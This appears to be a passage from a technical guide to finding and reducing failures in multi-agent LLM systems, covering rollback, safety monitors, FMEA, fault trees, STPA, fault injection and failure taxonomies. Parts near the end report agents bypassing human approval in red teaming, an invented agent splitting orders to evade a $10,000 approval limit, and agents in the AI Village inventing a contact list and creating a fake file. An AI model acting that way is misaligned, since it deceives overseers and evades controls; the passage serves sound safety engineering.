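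Incomplete rollback can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored GPT-5.4's context but not its files, its success rate fell to 43.9%, because the files no longer matched the agent's record of them. When they restored the files but not the context, the rate was 65.9%, slightly higher than without rollback. When they restored both but gave the agent no notes on what had gone wrong, it was 51.2%.

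The monitor, a small model that blocked actions it considered unsafe, nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate but hardly changed that of the weaker GPT-5.4 mini. This is consistent with the expected effect of false alarms, since a better agent takes more good actions that the monitor can wrongly block. However, the success rate does not measure how much harm the monitor prevented, which was its purpose.

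Starting again can also be worse than continuing. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, starting again lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 78.7% to 70.8%, while rollback raised it to 83.1%.

In these tests, a program alerted the agent when it had failed. Yu, Yao and colleagues studied the harder case in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), where a model must judge for itself whether the work is going wrong. They averaged success across household tasks, science experiments and general-assistant questions.

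| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without explicit recovery | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Agent revises its own work | 34.2% | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| Earlier rollback method | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| New rollback method | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

The earlier method badly hurt DeepSeek-V3's performance. It rolled back about three times per science task, while the new method rolled back about once. The new method reviews the work more often when it seems to be going wrong and keeps notes on what the agent learned. Reviewing at fixed intervals led to more reviews and rollbacks but lowered DeepSeek-V3's success on the science tasks from 76.8% to 69.0%. Like a false alarm, each unnecessary rollback throws away good work.

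### Choosing a component to add

An added component reduces failures if it corrects more errors than it causes, which depends on the errors already in the system. A program that recalculates the analyst's growth rates would catch nearly every arithmetic error and almost never flag a correct result, so it would be worth having even if such errors were rare. It would not detect sales figures from the wrong year. A second reviewer with the same model and the same search results would probably miss what the first one missed and add false alarms of its own. Giving the first reviewer access to independent sales records would help more, because it could then catch errors that it now shares with the searcher.

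A central position does not make a component a good checker. In tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams with a central orchestrator failed about as often as single agents.

A required component also adds its own failures. If the system cannot release a report without the second reviewer's approval, and that reviewer is unavailable in 1% of runs, 1% of reports are late. The client may accept late reports in exchange for fewer wrong ones, but not if the reviewer prevents only one wrong report in a thousand.

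Where a check is placed matters most when the system cannot undo an action. AgentRewind can restore files in the agent's workspace but cannot undo a network request. Likewise, the report-writing system cannot take back a forecast that the client has already used to order a factory. A check on the market size therefore has to come before delivery, when a false alarm may require no more than another search.

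## Methods for finding system failures before they happen

An engineer who has designed the report-writing system but not yet released it has no failed runs to learn from. Designers of aircraft and chemical plants have the same problem, and safety engineers have developed several ways to search a design for possible failures. Some need only a description of the system, while others involve running it and deliberately disturbing it.

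### Starting from each component's faults

In **failure mode and effects analysis** (FMEA), an engineer goes through the components one at a time, lists the ways each could fail and works out how each failure would affect the whole system. In a common version, the engineer then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings.

| Agent | Possible failure | Effect on the report | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
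|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Takes a figure for the wrong year | Wrong market size | 8 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| Planner | Leaves out one of the client's requirements | Covers the wrong products | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| Writer | Misplaces a decimal point | One wrong number | 7 | 2 | 3 | 42 |
| Reviewer | Is unavailable | Arrives late | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

On these ratings, the engineer would improve the searcher first. But the ratings are judgments, and multiplying them can rank a severe failure below a moderate one. A failure rated 4 on all three scales scores 64, while one rated 10 for severity and 2 on the other two scores only 40, even if it could bankrupt the client.

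FMEA makes the engineer think about every agent, including those that rarely cause trouble, but it is much weaker at finding failures caused by a combination of agents' actions. The reviewer flagged the client's only forecast for having one source, and the writer then deleted it. The table has no row for this failure because both agents did as they were told. An engineer could add "deletes a claim that the client needs" to the writer's failures, but the method wouldn't help them think of it. The detection score of 6 for the searcher's mistake is also too low if the reviewer relies on the same web page.

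### Working back from a bad outcome

A **fault tree** begins with an unwanted outcome, such as a report with the wrong market size, and branches down to the events that could cause it. The engineer joins events with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all must happen. In a simple tree, the market size is wrong if the searcher or the writer makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it. If the searcher makes a mistake in 5% of reports, the writer makes one in 2%, and the reviewer misses 10% of mistakes, the chance of a wrong market size is (1 − 0.95 × 0.98) × 0.1, or about 0.7%.

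This calculation assumes that the events are independent, but in the earlier example the reviewer missed 80% of the searcher's mistakes because it found the same bad page. The engineer can correct the tree by adding the misleading page as an event that makes both agents fail. If such pages account for 3.9 of the searcher's 5 percentage points, 3.9% of reports will have the wrong market size because of them. The searcher's other mistakes add about 0.1 percentage points, bringing the total to the example's 4%.

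The corrected tree also shows where the system is weakest. A **minimal cut set** is a group of events that together cause the outcome, none of which can be left out. In the original tree, each cut set contained two events, a mistake and the reviewer's failure to catch it. In the corrected tree, the misleading page is a cut set on its own. However, the engineer has to know about the shared page to add it to the tree, and can get the figure of 3.9 only by running the two agents together.

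Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected FMEA and fault trees for studying how an AI company could lose control of the coding agents it uses internally. They argue that both methods trace accidents to failures of individual parts and so miss hazards that arise from interactions. This is a little unfair to fault trees, since an engineer can add "the reviewer's and writer's instructions conflict" to one as easily as a broken part. But fault tree analysis has no procedure for discovering such a conflict.

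### Looking for unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed **Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis** (STPA) to find hazards that can exist even when every component works as designed. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, such as a client building a factory for nonexistent buyers, and identifies the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who controls whom and what feedback each controller receives, and considers how each control action could be unsafe. For the reviewer's action of flagging a claim, the possibilities include the following.

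| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The reviewer does not flag a claim when it should | A wrong market size reaches the client |
| The reviewer flags a claim when it should not | The writer deletes the only forecast for 2030 |
| The reviewer flags a claim at the wrong time | The client has already acted on an early draft |
| The reviewer stops too soon or continues too long | The draft goes back and forth until the client's deadline has passed |

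The deleted forecast appears in the second row, although neither agent is broken. The analyst then asks how this could happen. Perhaps the reviewer never receives the client's question, or the planner receives no report of what the writer has removed. Either explanation suggests a design requirement, for example that the writer needs the planner's approval to delete an answer to the client's question.

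System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) takes a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a system with only five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that lead to losses. Language models can help, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at checking each action against a list of ways it could go wrong. But the tool doing the analysis can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and found hazards including unlogged model calls and a report sent out with validation errors remaining.

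*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains that STPA models control and feedback rather than focusing on reliability or the likelihood of a risk. STPA can therefore find failures that a calculation based on the individual parts would leave out, but it cannot estimate how often they will happen.

### What published analyses found

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent at a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents. One related method, which checks whether a planned control structure is complete, turned up about 50 items, including four control actions with no named person or group to carry them out. For instance, they found someone in the documents who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. STPA drew attention to delays, because a correct order to stop an agent is useless if it comes too late.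 The third method, which examines normal variation in daily work, suggested that safeguards could gradually become less independent and less well matched to the risks without any one of them failing.

These are gaps in public documents, and the companies may have filled them internally. Carlucci and colleagues also note that other analysts would plausibly have found different hazards. Because they did not apply FMEA or fault trees to the same company, their results do not show what those methods would have missed.

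*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to the development of text-to-image systems. Its lead author carried out three analyses with each method, spending 10 to 12 hours on each. Because the same person led all six, findings from the first analysis of a development stage could influence the second, so differences in the results may not come from the methods alone.

Ordinary STPA may also miss hazards inside the models. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposed an extended version that covers training data and the layers of a model, and compared it with ordinary STPA on an emergency braking system. In the report-writing system, ordinary STPA would treat the searcher's model as a single component. An analyst could conclude that the searcher might take a figure for the wrong year without asking what in its training makes this likely.

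### Inserting faults into a running system

All these analyses depend on what the analyst can imagine an agent doing. Engineers can also run the system and insert faults to see what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dangerous or too dependent on timing for engineers to wait for them to occur.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, inserted 15 kinds of fault into three existing multi-agent systems.

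| Where the fault went in | Faults |
|---|---|
| An agent's instructions | Conflicting roles; an order to trust another agent blindly |
| The user's request | Contradictory requirements; vague wording |
| An agent's output | An unworkable plan; missing key information; invented facts; the wrong tool; wrong values for a tool; badly formatted values |
| The conversation history | Lost messages; too little room for context |
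| The routing of messages | Messages returned to the sender; repeated messages; messages to the wrong agents |

A language model wrote the faults that had to look plausible, such as false facts in place of verified ones, and ordinary software inserted most of the others. Of the three systems, MetaGPT passes programming work down a line of agents that share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send answers back for correction. Camel has two agents that shop online together. Each system ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3.

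The main measure was a robustness score. It is the share of tasks the system could still complete with a fault, out of those it completed without one. The ranges in the table cover both models.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Order to trust blindly | 0% | 6–71% |
| Conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague request | 14% or less | 17–41% |
| Unworkable plan | 44–56% | over 89% |
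| Misrouted or repeated messages | over 93% | not tested |

MetaGPT handled misrouted and repeated messages well because ordinary software filters them out before any agent reads them. Later agents could also recover missing information from its shared message pool, so MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its successes when a key detail disappeared, compared with about 67% for Camel.

The instruction to trust blindly did the most damage. In Table-Critic, Jia and colleagues instructed the judge to accept every answer and then put mistakes into the answers. The system kept only 6% of its successes with GPT-5, which followed the instruction, and 71% with DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored it. Without faults, Table-Critic was more accurate with GPT-5 than with DeepSeek-V3 (87% against 78%), so a developer who tested only normal runs would not have expected this result. But GPT-5 was more robust when agents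 in MetaGPT received invented facts, keeping 45% of its successes against 23% for DeepSeek-V3.

Jia and colleagues conclude that loops of checking and correction protect a system better than a straight line of agents. The results fit this, but the three systems also did different work, so the arrangement of agents may not explain all of the difference. Some low scores are hard to avoid in any design. For example, if the request changes from sorting a table by revenue to organising it "appropriately", no agent can know what the user originally wanted without asking. Each task also ran only once without an inserted fault, so some successes were probably lucky and would not have recurred in a second fault-free run. This matters most for Camel, which completed only 33% to 38% of its tasks without a fault.

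The team also recorded whether each system reacted to a fault, whether it repaired the fault and whether it then finished the task. Whenever a system reacted to a faulty tool call, it repaired the call, but in the worst case it completed only a little over 61% of those tasks. An engineer who counted repairs would therefore have overestimated how many tasks succeeded.

MAS-FIRE measures how much damage each fault does, but not how often it occurs in normal use. An engineer needs both to turn robustness scores into a failure rate. A fault that occurs in 1% of runs and causes all of them to fail adds one percentage point to the failure rate. A fault that occurs in 10% of runs but causes only 7% of those to fail adds 0.7 points.

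The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records matching traces with and without a fault, but engineers still have to compare them by hand, and the tool does not yet insert faults into memory. Engineers can also use fuzzing, which automatically generates many varied inputs to look for failures. *FLARE* (2026) points out that fuzzing agents is difficult because they can behave in so many ways and their duties are scattered across prompts, code comments and settings files. A test can show that the writer was wrong to delete the forecast only if someone has specified that the report must answer the client's question.

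### Estimating the risk of a single run

Engineers who cannot remove every fault in advance can still try to stop bad reports from reaching clients. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) introduced IE-Prop (Interaction-Effect Propagation), which uses a trace to estimate how likely each agent is to be wrong. An operator could run it before delivery and hold back a risky report. IE-Prop needs the agent's finished response, so it cannot warn the analyst before the analyst uses a bad figure.

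IE-Prop first gives each agent a score b based on signs of its own uncertainty, such as how confident it claims to be. The score is in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right. A trained model then reads the exchange between the sender and the receiver and produces two adjustments to the receiver's score, δ₀ in case the sender was right and δ₁ in case it was wrong. If r is the sender's estimated risk of being wrong, the receiver's risk is

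σ(b + (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose the analyst's own signals imply a 20% risk, so b is about −1.39, and the exchange with the searcher gives a δ₀ of −0.5 and a δ₁ of 2. The analyst's risk rises to 24% if the searcher has a 30% risk of being wrong, and to 53% if the searcher's risk is 80%. If the analyst had noticed and rejected a doubtful figure, δ₁ could be negative, and a riskier searcher would then not make the analyst look worse. The analyst's risk becomes the value of r for the next agent, so risk accumulates along the chain.

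The researchers tested IE-Prop on teams of four agents that answered mathematics, medical and general questions. They measured how often it gave a wrong final answer a higher risk than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. Reading the exchanges between agents raised this score by about 0.05 on average over reading only the final agent's text. Tracking risk over several steps helped less. In chains of agents, a version that used only the previous agent's own signs of uncertainty averaged 0.631, and tracking risk over several steps raised this to 0.655, or about two more pairs ranked correctly out of every hundred.

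An earlier method, in which a wrong input can only increase the receiver's risk, still did better than IE-Prop in some tests with the largest model. That model had only 4 billion parameters, so IE-Prop's gains may differ for current agents. IE-Prop also has to learn from runs with known answers, so, like REPA, it predicts from measurements of agents working together rather than from separate tests of each one. Ganguly and colleagues describe HalluProp, which estimates risk before a run from how the agents are connected and how well each agent's role suits the question.

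### Lists of known failures

Several organisations publish lists of possible failures, which can help people fill in an FMEA table or choose faults to insert. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes six kinds of failure in systems that one organisation controls: spreading errors, miscommunication, shared weaknesses, conformity, poor understanding of what other agents know, and conflicting goals. It illustrates them with invented cases. In one, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. Another agent tells the public that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. The example explains how such a failure could happen but is not evidence of how often it does.

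The same institute's researchers cite experiments for many of the entries in their 2026 report for the Australian government, and they extend the list to agents that belong to different organisations. The two lists have largely the same authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Microsoft based its 2025 *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* on a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of existing and expected systems. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised it after a year of red teaming, in which specialists attacked deployed systems to find weaknesses. The attacks confirmed some of the original predictions and refuted others, and Microsoft added seven categories. Some of these concern technologies that became common only after the first version, such as agents that operate a computer through its screen, so not all seven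 were oversights.

| Entry | List | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading errors | Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Experiment in which later agents corrected few earlier errors |
| False consensus | Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Experiments on shared errors and conformity |
| Leaks of private information | Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Experiment with leaks in about 40% of meeting summaries |
| Drift in shared understanding | Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Mainly one documented incident |
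| Workers that keep running after their orchestrator stops | Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Mainly expert judgment |
| Conflicting goals | Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Mainly expert judgment, with an invented case |
| Bypassing human approval | Microsoft, 2026 | Frequent success in red teaming |
| Malicious plugins | Microsoft, 2026 | Real cases, including 336 plugins in one marketplace |

The incident behind the entry on drift happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

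For risks of single agents, Reid and colleagues recommend several guides, including the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance. They also cite this guide on the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own permission to perform an action for another agent that lacks that permission. This pattern is well known in ordinary software, so it is credible even without experiments on agents.

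Entries with experimental support are not necessarily the most important. Researchers can easily test whether agents conform to a majority, but not whether two companies' agents will slowly develop a harmful habit. Companies also have little reason to publish failures they caught in time, so the public record over-represents dramatic ones.

### Whether safe agents make a safe system

The 2025 report warns that agents can each be safe on their own but unsafe together. The deleted forecast proves this, because both agents would pass their own tests. Testing agents separately can still support some claims about the whole system.

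If an engineer tests each of the five agents 300 times and sees no failures, this is as good as 300 successful runs of the whole system, provided that the system fails only when an agent does, the agents fail independently and the tests resemble real work. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049), so the engineer could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. With agents, all three assumptions are doubtful. The system can fail through interactions between agents that each work correctly, agents that read the same web pages can fail together, and an agent that receives other agents' mistakes will see inputs unlike those in a clean test.

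A safety claim doesn't need these assumptions if one component can enforce it whatever the other components do. If every payment goes through a program that rejects amounts above $10,000, tests of that program can support the claim that no agent can make a larger payment. Such a claim may still be too narrow. In another of the 2025 report's invented cases, a purchasing agent avoids a $10,000 approval limit by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999.

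No single component can guarantee that a report answers the client's question, so the engineer has to test the assembled system. In 2026, Reid and colleagues recommended starting in an isolated environment with few agents and few permitted actions, letting the agents interact over several rounds and inserting faults where they hand work to each other. They acknowledge that such tests take a lot of resources. The number of possible states grows rapidly with each added agent, and each test has to be repeated because the same starting point can lead to different results. The agents and the links between them may also change after release. An engineer who gives the searcher a new model would have to test the whole system again, even if the new model does better on its own.
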